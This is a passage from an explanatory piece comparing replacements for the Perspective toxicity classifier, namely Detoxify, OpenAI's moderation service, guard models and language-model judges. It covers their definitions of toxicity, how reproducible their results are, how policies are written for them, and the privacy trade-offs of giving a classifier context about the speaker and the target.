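| Successor | Whose definition? | Can it use intention or target? |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Jigsaw's, through its labels | Only if the text reveals them |
| OpenAI's moderation service | OpenAI's, in thirteen fixed categories | Only if the text reveals them |
| Guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Whatever the user's written policy says | If the policy mentions them and the user supplies the facts |
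| General language models as judges | Whatever the prompt says | If the prompt mentions them and the user supplies the facts |

Detoxify is the closest replacement for Perspective, and anyone can download a copy that will never change. But it covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen, and has the same problems with swearing and minority groups. OpenAI's service is free, as Perspective was, and OpenAI can likewise replace the model at any time. It doesn't report a single toxicity score, so *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* uses the highest of its category scores instead.

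A guard model is a language model that checks text against a written policy. The policy could be Jigsaw's definition or a rule such as "flag any suggestion that someone doesn't belong here because of their ethnicity". That rule would cover "Perhaps your family would feel more at home in another country" without anyone having to predict who will leave. Another site's policy could allow swearing unless it is aimed at a participant.

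This flexibility makes results harder to compare. Two researchers who both report "toxicity" from the same guard model may have given it different policies. Hartmann and colleagues warn that people track prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models. Researchers can avoid this by publishing the exact policy and keeping a copy of the model. If they use a commercial language model as the judge, they can publish the prompt, but the company can still change or withdraw the model.

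A model can also judge badly under a good policy, as Claude Haiku 5.5's trouble with the word "you" shows. If a policy is to "flag comments that are meant to hurt", the model has to guess the writer's purpose from the text, as an annotator would.

The target is easier to supply, because a site usually knows whom a reply is addressed to. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to accept information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, and to indicate when this information is missing. They admit that this would require holding more personal data, including data on the people a leak could hurt most. For example, a woman who reports that a comment singled her out for her religion would have to trust whoever runs the classifier with that fact.
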